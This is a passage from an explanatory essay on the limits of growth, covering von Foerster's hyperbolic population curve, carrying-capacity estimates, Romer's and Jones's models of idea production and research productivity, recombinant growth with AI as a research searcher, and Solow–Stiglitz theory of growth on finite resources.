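The anthropologist Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, objects that capacity in this model can never be lost. A real society may raise its capacity by exhausting soil or groundwater, only for it to fall later. Stutz therefore adds a loss of capacity from consumption that grows faster than the population, so that beyond some population size an extra person can reduce capacity.

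### Did larger populations grow faster?

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they communicate and form coalitions, so crowding may help them more than it hurts. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

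This formula predicts an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Its growth exponent is about 2.01, almost the same as in Cohen's model when the constant c is above 1.

| World population, billions | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula appeared to work until about 1993, but by then its growth rate had been wrong for nearly two decades. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's kept rising and overtook it in the mid-1970s. The actual population had started ahead of the formula's prediction, so the prediction didn't catch up until the 1990s. Demographers had also noticed that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The formula's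 doubling time is about half the time left before its predicted population becomes infinite, so it would have fallen below nine months in mid-2025.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer tested the underlying idea against population estimates going back a million years. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, that everyone can use each invention, and that the population soon rises to the number that the available technology can feed. Under these assumptions, doubling the population doubles the rate of invention, which doubles the population's growth rate. The estimates broadly fit this prediction, with growth rising from well under 1% per thousand years to about 2% per year as the population grew.

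Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted some 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Americas from the Old World, and Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Australia. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest before Europeans restored contact. In 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had the simplest technology of the regions still inhabited, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

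This comparison is better evidence than a single world curve because it covers several separate populations, but it covers only five. Estimates of Tasmania's population density overlap with or exceed Australia's, so the ranking of those two depends on technology alone. Larger regions also tend to have more plants and animals that people can domesticate, so the Old World's lead could be partly due to wheat, rice, horses and cattle.

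The long curve also does not establish the mechanism. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted it with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, then sped up gradually. It followed the hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity around now, only from about 1700 to 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700, when the annual increase in population quadrupled, to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If so, people raised their ceiling partly by using up fuels that can run out.

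A curve of this shape can also arise without feedback from population to technology. *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models* shows that it appears when a population contains groups that grow exponentially at different rates. The fastest-growing groups become a larger share of the population, so the average growth rate rises even though no group speeds up.

The economist Javier Birchenall thinks von Foerster's real mistake was to treat the conditions of one era as permanent. In a *Science* essay described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

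### Scarcity or choice?

The reversal came in the early 1960s. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual growth rate reached its highest level on record in 1962–63 and has fallen fairly steadily since, as the population has grown. At first sight, this looks like the second half of an S-curve, with humanity approaching the limit of its resources.

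But a population that runs short of food normally stops growing because more of its members die. Since 1962, human life expectancy has increased, and growth has slowed because people have had fewer children. The slowdown also didn't follow the geographic pattern expected of a food shortage. Bradshaw and colleagues found that it began in Europe and North America in the late 1950s or early 1960s and reached sub-Saharan Africa last, in 2010. DASIL also considers rising incomes and changed decisions about children a more likely cause than a fixed carrying capacity.

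Scarcity could still influence those decisions. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that people may choose smaller families because they perceive crowding or competition for resources, and expensive housing could have a similar effect. These pressures probably contributed to the decline, but they cannot easily explain why fertility fell first where people were richest. The evidence favours choice as the main cause, with better education, access to contraception and lower child mortality making smaller families possible and attractive.

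Kremer's model allows for this outcome because it has population growth rising with income among the poor and falling with income among the rich. More people still produced more inventions, and inventions still produced more food, but the extra food no longer led to more people because families spent their gains on other things. The reversal therefore isn't evidence of how many people the Earth could have fed.

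This weakens a comparison that Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues make with AI. They find that von Foerster's curve described population well for about 290 years before growth slowed, and conclude that general constraints can likewise prevent runaway AI growth. Parents who grew richer had fewer children, but AI companies have so far spent growing revenue on more computing power. AI would slow down in the same way only if its owners stopped reinvesting.

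### Estimating a sustainable population

Bradshaw and colleagues nevertheless use the history of growth to estimate two limits for humanity. They plot the annual growth rate against population size and divide the record into phases. From 1800 to 1949, which they call the facilitation phase, the growth rate rose as the population increased. From 1950 to 1961, the two had no clear relationship. In the negative phase, from 1962 onwards, the annual growth rate fell by about 0.24 percentage points for each additional billion people.

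The upper estimate comes from extending this last trend. The fitted line falls from about 2.85% growth at a population of zero to zero growth at around 12 billion people. The published range is 11.7 to 12.4 billion, which the population would reach between 2067 and 2076.

Bradshaw and colleagues treat the lower estimate, about 2.5 billion, as sustainable. They define it as the population at which growth was fastest during the facilitation phase, and they date that peak growth, 1.1% a year, to 1929–30. Standard estimates put the 1930 population at only about 2.1 billion, and it is unclear how the paper gets from that date to 2.5 billion.

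A more serious problem is that neither number includes information about food, water, soil or energy. The fitted line for 1800–1949 slopes upwards, so it has no upper point at which growth reaches zero. The 2.5 billion marks where one historical pattern ended. A population's growth rate, whether fast or slow, doesn't show whether it is exhausting its resources.

The paper supports this with a separate calculation based on the ecological footprint, which compares what people consume with what the Earth regenerates. Humanity uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths. If it should use only half of one, the population is 3.4 times too large and should be 2.35 billion. But the target of half an Earth is a choice about how much to leave for other species and for safety. A target of one whole Earth would give 4.7 billion, which does not agree with 2.5 billion.

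The upper estimate has a different weakness, which is that the line does not establish that population size caused the slowdown. Population has risen every year since 1962, so anything else that changed steadily over that period, such as girls' years of schooling or the share of people living in cities, would fit the growth rate about as well. If fertility was the real cause, forecasts should be based on fertility. The United Nations does this and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, as Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) reports. Yakovenko fits a different curve to population alone and gets a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The population is already about 8.3 billion, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

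Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They warn that logistic models cannot necessarily predict the future, and they distinguish the 12 billion at which growth might stop from the number the Earth could sustain. They also cite a review of 94 earlier estimates of the limit, which range from 650 million to 288 billion depending mainly on what technology the estimators assumed. Their strongest argument, which does not depend on the fitted lines, is that fossil fuels supply much of the energy and fertiliser behind today's harvests, while burning them damages the climate those harvests need. The added capacity can be lost unless people find a replacement before the fuels run out or the climate can no longer support the harvests.

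## Ideas as an input: not used up, but harder to find

Inventions raised the number of people the Earth could feed, and they did not run short as more people used them. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property, called nonrivalry, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Whether such growth can continue forever also depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

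Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, starts from two properties of goods. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents someone else's, and *excludable* if its owner can stop others from using it. A loaf of bread is both. A design is nonrival, although a patent can make it partly excludable. Romer contrasts designs with the ability to add, which is rival because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

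Romer's main example is a firm that makes hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes "2 trillion megabytes" but must mean bytes.) A second factory using the same design and another 100 workers doubles output to 4 million megabytes. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input, including design work, would then triple the original output.

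Let X stand for the inputs that a firm has to duplicate, such as factories and workers, and A for its designs. Doubling X alone doubles output, because the second factory can do what the first one does. If better designs raise output, doubling A as well must more than double it. In the simplest case, output is A × X, so doubling both quadruples it.

Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, no matter how many people share it. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares computers with spreadsheet programs. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but someone only has to write the program once.

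### Romer's equation for new ideas

Romer assumes that researchers can learn from every earlier design. A patent on a widget stops others from making widgets, but they can still study the patent and use what they learn to design something else. If L is the number of researchers (Romer weights them by education and experience) and δ measures their productivity, then

dA/dt = δLA

An engineer today discovers more than an equally trained engineer did a hundred years ago, because A is larger. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL. This is the growth law with p = 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, much as doubling the population doubles the rate of invention in Kremer's model.

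This steady growth depends on A having an exponent of exactly 1. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year. With an exponent of 0.9, the growth rate falls by about 7% each time A doubles, and after ten doublings it is down to 1%. With an exponent of 1.1, A reaches infinity after 500 years.

Romer knew this and wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose an exponent of 1 because it made the algebra easy and because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking. He thought that whether they would eventually dwindle was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

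### Jones's equation

If more researchers mean faster growth, then growth should have accelerated as research expanded. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and amended the equation. In the notation he later adopted, it reads

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year. If λ is 0.75, they make only 1.68 times as many, because some of them find the same things. In principle, λ could exceed 1 if researchers helped one another enough.

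The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. At β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation is Romer's. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still make each researcher more productive, but less than proportionally. At β = 1, a researcher adds the same amount to A every year, and above 1 the amount shrinks. With the number of researchers fixed, the equation becomes the growth law with p = 1 − β, so p is below 1 whenever β is above zero.

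To find the long-run growth rate, divide the equation by A:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

This stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn. If A grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

Technology eventually grows r times as fast as the number of researchers, where r = λ/β is the *return to research*. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a research workforce that grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. Each doubling takes eight times as many researchers as the last, because 2³ = 8. The eventual growth rate doesn't depend on researcher productivity, δ, so a permanent improvement in research methods, or a permanent subsidy, makes technology better at every later date without changing that rate.

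### What happens when researchers stop multiplying

All cases in the table use λ = 1 and β = 3 and start with technology at 1, growing at 1% a year. They differ only in how the number of researchers changes over time.

| Level of technology | Researchers grow 3% a year | Number stays constant | Researchers decline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 100 years | 2.72 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
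| After 500 years | 148 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| After 1,000 years | 22,000 | 3.14 | 1.59 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 1.59 |

Ideas are not used up or forgotten in any of these columns. With a constant number of researchers, technology rises without limit but ever more slowly. The first doubling takes 233 years and the second almost 1,900. The input that runs short is researchers, because steady exponential growth requires their number to keep multiplying. By year 500, the second column requires more than three million times as many as today.

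A shrinking workforce puts a ceiling on technology. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all the research they will ever do equals what today's workforce would do in 100 years. Technology therefore levels off at 1.59, the level a constant workforce would reach in a century.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. If income per person starts out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, he finds that income per person would level off 60–90% above today's, depending on the values of λ and β. Even Romer's more optimistic equation gives a ceiling of about 2.7 times today's income. Jones takes the possibility seriously because women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in the UN's 2019 figures, while a stable population needs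 slightly more than two. In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to adopt the best policies can still end up with the Empty Planet result after adopting them.

Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, fewer barriers to people and capital going where they were most productive, and a rising share of people who work in research. None of these other sources can continue indefinitely. The share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones therefore expects growth to slow unless something else, such as AI that replaces researchers, makes up for it.

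Better researchers cannot easily substitute for more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive. But the next generation has to start from scratch, and is no more productive after its own 20 years. An AI system's skill is software, so under Romer's distinction it is closer to a design than to human skill. Its owner can copy it as cheaply as a design, although every running copy still occupies chips.

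Knowledge can also go out of date. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model both obsolescence and the increasing difficulty of discovery. If difficulty rises steeply enough as knowledge accumulates, new ideas can come too slowly to replace outdated ones. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discovery becomes easier, and the cycle repeats. They describe the parameter values that produce the most complicated cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate for any real economy. In their model, too, long-run growth depends on population growth.

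### Measuring research productivity

The predictions of Jones's equation depend on whether β is above zero. The best-known test is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; final version 2020). It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. This ratio stays constant if Romer's equation is right, but falls as technology advances if β is above zero.

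"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This count includes spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if employers pay them less.

Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, around 35% a year, held steady from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and found that effective research had risen 18-fold over the period. Research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, so each doubling of density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

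For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared growth in yield per acre with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. Research effort rose between 3-fold and 25-fold depending on the crop, according to ZME Science, while yields grew no faster. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, the paper compared research effort with reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and again found a decline of about 5% a year. In the pharmaceutical industry, research effort rose by 6% a year from the early 1970s, while the number of approved drugs per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year.

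The same calculation for the whole US economy uses total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It showed that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the individual firms sampled.

Annual rates of decline make these cases look alike, but Jones's estimates of β differ enormously.

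| | Annual fall in research productivity | β, assuming λ = 1 | Increase in researchers needed each time the technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 15% |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 3 | 8-fold |
| Corn and soybeans | about 5% (all four crops) | 6–7 | 64-fold to 128-fold |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β. This is because chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period for only an 18-fold increase in research. Crop yields rose much less, so each doubling took far more research. Doubling all the research ever done on chips would double their density five times over, a return to research of 5. For the US economy, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a return of about 0.32 from the same data, so doubling all past research would raise productivity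 by only a quarter. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but the implications for how far research can go are very different. When Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to AI research, the size of β for software therefore matters much more than its being above zero.

### Objections to the measure

The most basic objection is to how Bloom and colleagues count ideas. They define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces a constant percentage improvement each year, a choice the OECD describes as the heart of the dispute. A fixed team of plant breeders that adds two bushels per acre every year is arguably as productive as ever, but by this measure its productivity is falling, because two bushels is a shrinking percentage of a rising yield. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

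Counting transistors added, rather than percentage growth, reverses the conclusion about chips. A researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971, because the same 35% growth applied to a vastly larger number. The conclusion stays the same for the economy as a whole, where a β of 3 means that even absolute improvements have become harder. Percentages are the right unit for judging whether growth can sustain itself, since they determine whether growth is slower or faster than exponential.

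In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by that year's researchers. In agriculture, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many later years and gradually loses its value. Accounting for the delay alone cannot remove the measured decline in research productivity if research has grown steadily, because the research of 20 years ago grew steadily too. The loss of value is a more serious problem for their measure. Pests and diseases adapt, so some research only keeps yields from falling. As that share grows, the remaining research could be more productive than the totals suggest.

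Research may also have spread across more products. If the numbers of researchers and products both rise 20-fold, the average team per product stays the same size, and there is no reason to expect faster growth. Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies to avoid this problem, but they had to estimate how much of each company's research concerned chips. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010. Their main alternative ways of dividing up the spending put the rise in research effort between 8-fold and 26-fold, so research productivity clearly fell, but by an uncertain amount.

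The decline doesn't seem confined to individual technologies. The figure for the whole economy ought to capture gains from new technologies replacing old ones, as electricity replaced steam, and it shows the same decline. It is less precise than the figure for chips, though, because it relies on total factor productivity, which also changes when workers and capital move between firms. A 2020 follow-up, mentioned on the blog Nintil, applied the same method abroad and found similar results.

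Finally, duplication could account for part of the decline. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, β for the US economy is about 2 instead of 3. Either way, r is roughly a third, so this correction makes little difference to long-run growth. Together, the objections make β uncertain, but zero is still implausible for all the technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied.

### More combinations than anyone can test

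Ideas could be getting harder to find because few remain. The opposite view starts from the observation that most new ideas combine old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells the example of Thomas Edison, who came up with electric home lighting by combining his "electric candle" with the existing idea of a gas network.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties and can then breed from each successful cross. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 1,000 can form nearly half a million. If researchers could try every new pair and a fixed share of pairs worked, a large enough stock of ideas would grow faster than any exponential.

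But trying a pair takes time and money, and the number of untried pairs eventually exceeds what any economy can afford to test. After that, extra possibilities add nothing. In Weitzman's model, income pays for testing and successful tests raise income, so income eventually grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the share spent on research. Growth is therefore limited by the capacity to turn possible ideas into working ones, even if the supply of possible ideas is infinite.

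The supply of ideas of any given length is finite, but nobody will run out of recipes to try. A recipe made up of 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, whereas the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. People could still run out of recipes better than the ones they have. Whether they do depends on how rare the good ones are.

Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) takes up this question. In the simplest version, the quality of recipes follows a thin-tailed distribution, in which excellent recipes are extremely rare. Suppose the average quality is 1 and recipes become 2.7 times rarer with each additional unit of quality. About one recipe in 1,100 then exceeds 7, and about one in 1.2 million exceeds 14, so doubling the quality of the best find from 7 to 14 takes about a thousand times as many tests. If the number of tests grows exponentially, the best recipe improves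 by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Combinations can offset this rarity. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, since every existing recipe can include it or leave it out. The table compares a world where every recipe is tested with one where testing capacity grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best quality if all are tested | Best quality if testing only doubles |
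|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1 million | 14.4 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28.3 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 56.0 | 9.6 |

When researchers can search all the recipes, doubling the number of ingredients makes the best recipe about twice as good. Exponential growth in ingredients therefore produces exponential growth in quality, even though good recipes are rare. Supplying those ingredients still takes a growing number of researchers in Jones's model, so long-run growth depends on population much as it did in his 1995 model.

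The last column shows how much the results depend on search. No laboratory could test a trillion recipes one at a time, so researchers must rule out most combinations without trying them. A chemist who knows which kinds of molecule are unstable can skip millions of them. AI could move research towards the better column by predicting which candidates are worth testing, as it already does for some drugs and materials. But if quality has a fixed maximum, as an engine's efficiency does, extra combinations only bring the best one closer to that maximum, however good the search is.

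### A model of AI and recombination

A better searcher may not try to combine more distant ideas. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, ideas form a network in which the distance between two ideas measures how dissimilar they are. Firms choose how far apart the ideas they try to combine should be. A more distant combination is less likely to succeed, but it improves the technology more and makes more combinations possible afterwards, as econophysics did by applying methods from physics to financial markets. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it.

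Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI carries out a share of the research tasks and makes success more likely at every distance, most of all for distant combinations. This alone would encourage firms to be bolder. But their rivals also have AI, so innovations arrive more often and each monopoly is shorter. Bold firms suffer most, because a distant success creates opportunities that rivals can use to displace them. Under some conditions, automating more research therefore leads firms to attempt more distant combinations up to a point, and closer ones after that.

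Growth need not slow as steps get smaller, if innovations come more often. Expected growth equals the number of innovations per year multiplied by the logarithm of the improvement from each. Four innovations a year that each improve technology by 5% give about the same growth as ten that each improve it by 2%. If there are still ten a year but each improves technology by only 1%, growth halves. The model allows either outcome, depending on how fast the distance falls.

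Evidence on AI's actual effect is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of natural science papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. They also cite Hill and Stein's finding that basic research shifted towards proteins with previously unknown structures after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. An AI tool may thus draw researchers towards subjects with plenty of data or open up subjects that lacked it. The model cannot predict which effect will dominate, because it assumes the advantage for distant combinations.

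### Mathematics as a test case

Slow progress in a field may mean that few findable ideas remain, or that the existing researchers are searching in the wrong way. Observing only those researchers cannot show which explanation is right. Observing a new kind of searcher can, and one became available in mathematics in 2026.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July, somebody using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day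 because of a sign error. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on about 9% of them.

Those problems had solutions that a different searcher could find, even though human progress was lacking. This is some evidence that a fall in research productivity does not always mean a shortage of ideas. Part of the fall may reflect the habits and limited numbers of human researchers.

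A burst of solved problems is weaker evidence that the ideas will keep coming. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, if a new searcher permanently multiplies research effort by ten, growth immediately becomes ten times as fast. It then slows as the easier discoveries run out, returning to its old rate when A^β has risen tenfold. With a β of 3, that happens after technology has slightly more than doubled. With a β of 0.2, it happens only after a 100,000-fold improvement. Both cases would start with a burst of solved problems, so a better test would be whether later models, given the same computing power, make as much progress on the problems that remain.

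Mathematics also suits a fast searcher unusually well because checking a result can take so little work. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. In AI research, by contrast, a convincing idea for a better training method may still fail, and researchers often find out only by training a model. A system that proposes ideas a hundred times faster may therefore just lengthen the queue of ideas waiting for chips to test them, which is another form of Weitzman's limit.

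A proof also does not normally improve the system that found it. Disproving Erdős's conjecture did not make the model better at mathematics. The result could improve AI only if developers used it to train a successor or found in it a method that applied to AI. The successes of 2026 show that AI can search for ideas well in one field. For recursive self-improvement, the ideas it finds must also make it better at finding ideas, by enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding more.

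## Finite matter and energy: how far knowledge can stretch them

Testing ideas requires machines, which need metal and electricity. Unlike an idea, a barrel of oil can be used only once, and the Earth receives a limited amount of sunlight. The limit on growth therefore depends on how much people can get out of each unit of a finite resource.

### Why a finite stock need not stop growth

Suppose a country has a fixed stock of oil and each year burns 1% of what remains. The oil never runs out, because annual use shrinks along with the stock, and all future use adds up to the original stock. At any date, the remaining oil would last 100 years at that year's rate of use.

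Output can rise while oil use falls. Suppose the elasticity of output with respect to oil is 0.1. If oil use falls by 1% a year and nothing else changes, output falls by 0.1% a year. If technical progress adds more than 0.1% a year, output still grows.

| | Oil left | Output, no progress | Output, 0.5% progress a year | Output per barrel, 0.5% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
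| After 100 years | 37% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 4 |
| After 500 years | 0.7% | 0.61 | 7.4 | 1,100 |
| After 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.37 | 55 | 1.2 million |

As the last column shows, this growth requires a barrel of oil to eventually yield over a million times as much output as it does today, and that multiple must keep rising forever. Growth can continue forever on a finite stock only if output per unit of the resource has no upper limit.

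### The conditions for lasting consumption

Economists worked out the theory in response to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report warning that resource depletion and pollution could bring economic collapse. Robert Solow joked that he had been "suckered into reading" it, as Couix (2019) recounts in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*. In 1974, a single journal issue included models by Solow, by Joseph Stiglitz, and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal.

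Solow asked whether a constant population could consume a constant amount forever without any technical progress. Machines and buildings, or capital (K), would have to make up for a shrinking flow of resources (R). With L for labour, output in the model is

Q = K^α R^β L^γ

where the exponents are elasticities that add up to 1. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Solow found that constant consumption is possible if and only if α is greater than β.

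A society that invests the same amount every year builds up capital in proportion to time, t. It can then hold output constant while resource use falls in proportion to 1/t^(α/β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that is 1/t³, so each doubling of capital cuts resource use to an eighth, and total use stays finite. If α equals β, use falls as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any finite stock eventually runs out.

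This result assumes that capital does not wear out. If a fixed share of machines breaks down each year, constant investment eventually pays only for replacements. Capital then stops growing, and unless technology improves, output must fall as the resource dwindles.

Stiglitz included technical progress, at a rate λ, and a population that grows at a rate n. Constant consumption per person is then possible if and only if

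n < λ/β

If β is 0.1 and the population grows by 1% a year, progress must exceed 0.1% a year. That rate is low by historical standards, which is why these models made many economists optimistic.

A society that can sustain its consumption may still choose not to. Dasgupta and Heal considered a society that maximises total wellbeing over time but gives less weight to people further in the future. Without technical progress, its consumption eventually falls towards zero even when Solow's condition holds. In Stiglitz's version, which includes technical progress, consumption per person keeps growing only if λ/β exceeds the rate at which the society discounts the future.

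### The elasticity of substitution

Cobb-Douglas makes the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources, σ, is always 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If copper becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour and firms respond by using 0.5% less copper per worker, σ is 0.5.

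The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows other values:

Q = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)Y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Let X be the scarce input, Y the plentiful one and a the weight on X. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Q = 2XY/(X + Y). If X stays at 1, output is 1 when Y is 1 and approaches but never reaches 2 as Y grows.

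| Plentiful input, Y | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 512 | none | none |

Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but its height depends heavily on σ and on the weights of the inputs. At σ = 0.9, output can rise 512-fold, and the curve looks much like the one without a ceiling until Y is very large. At σ = 0.5, lowering the weight on the scarce input to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10.

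Unlike a depletable stock, a flow such as sunlight can support output at the ceiling year after year. Solow noted that if output per unit of the resource is bounded, a finite stock can produce only a finite total, so the only level of consumption that can be sustained forever is zero.

Knowledge can raise these ceilings by making the scarce input more effective. At σ = 0.5, a technique that makes each unit of X twice as effective raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. A low σ therefore stops growth only if such improvements also run out.

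Stiglitz explained in his chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979), that the outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace the resource when hardly any of it is left, so measuring σ today does not settle the matter. It may be easy to replace the first half of an economy's oil but impossible to replace the last barrel. Or the last few barrels may prompt a switch to a technology that needs no oil.

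Stiglitz offered some historical evidence from land. When σ is well below 1, an input that becomes scarcer should take a growing share of national income. Land became much scarcer relative to people, yet its share fell from as much as half to far less. Either land was easier to replace than pessimists expected, or better farming had in effect created more of it. Stiglitz suspected that the data would not settle the dispute.

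### Does efficiency have a physical limit?

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wanted economics to account for the laws of thermodynamics, replied to Stiglitz in Smith's volume. He called the idea that capital can replace resources indefinitely a "conjuring trick". Capital is made of materials, so making more of it uses more resources. Workers and machines can reduce waste, but they cannot create the material they work on.

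The objection still has force, even though Solow's model counts the resources that go into capital by making capital out of output, which uses resources. In the model, capital must keep growing while the flow of resources shrinks towards zero, so the material in each new machine must also shrink towards zero. Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, later compared this to baking a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

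Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered Daly that economists measure output by the value of its services. A pound of aluminium will always contain a pound of aluminium, but a drink can now uses far less of it than cans did a few years earlier. People once ran regressions on calculating machines that weighed many pounds, and now use calculators that weigh a few ounces. Machines made from abundant materials can also save scarce ones. Daly's cake is a poor comparison for goods like these, because the value of a calculation doesn't depend on the weight of the machine that performs it.

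Stiglitz also said that he had intended the models for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously. Georgescu-Roegen had already attacked this defence in 1979. He argued that the models leave the long-run problem unsolved if growth can continue only in the near future, and that they do imply something about the long run if it can continue in every future period. He accepted that a better design may provide the same service with less matter or energy, but insisted that these savings are limited.

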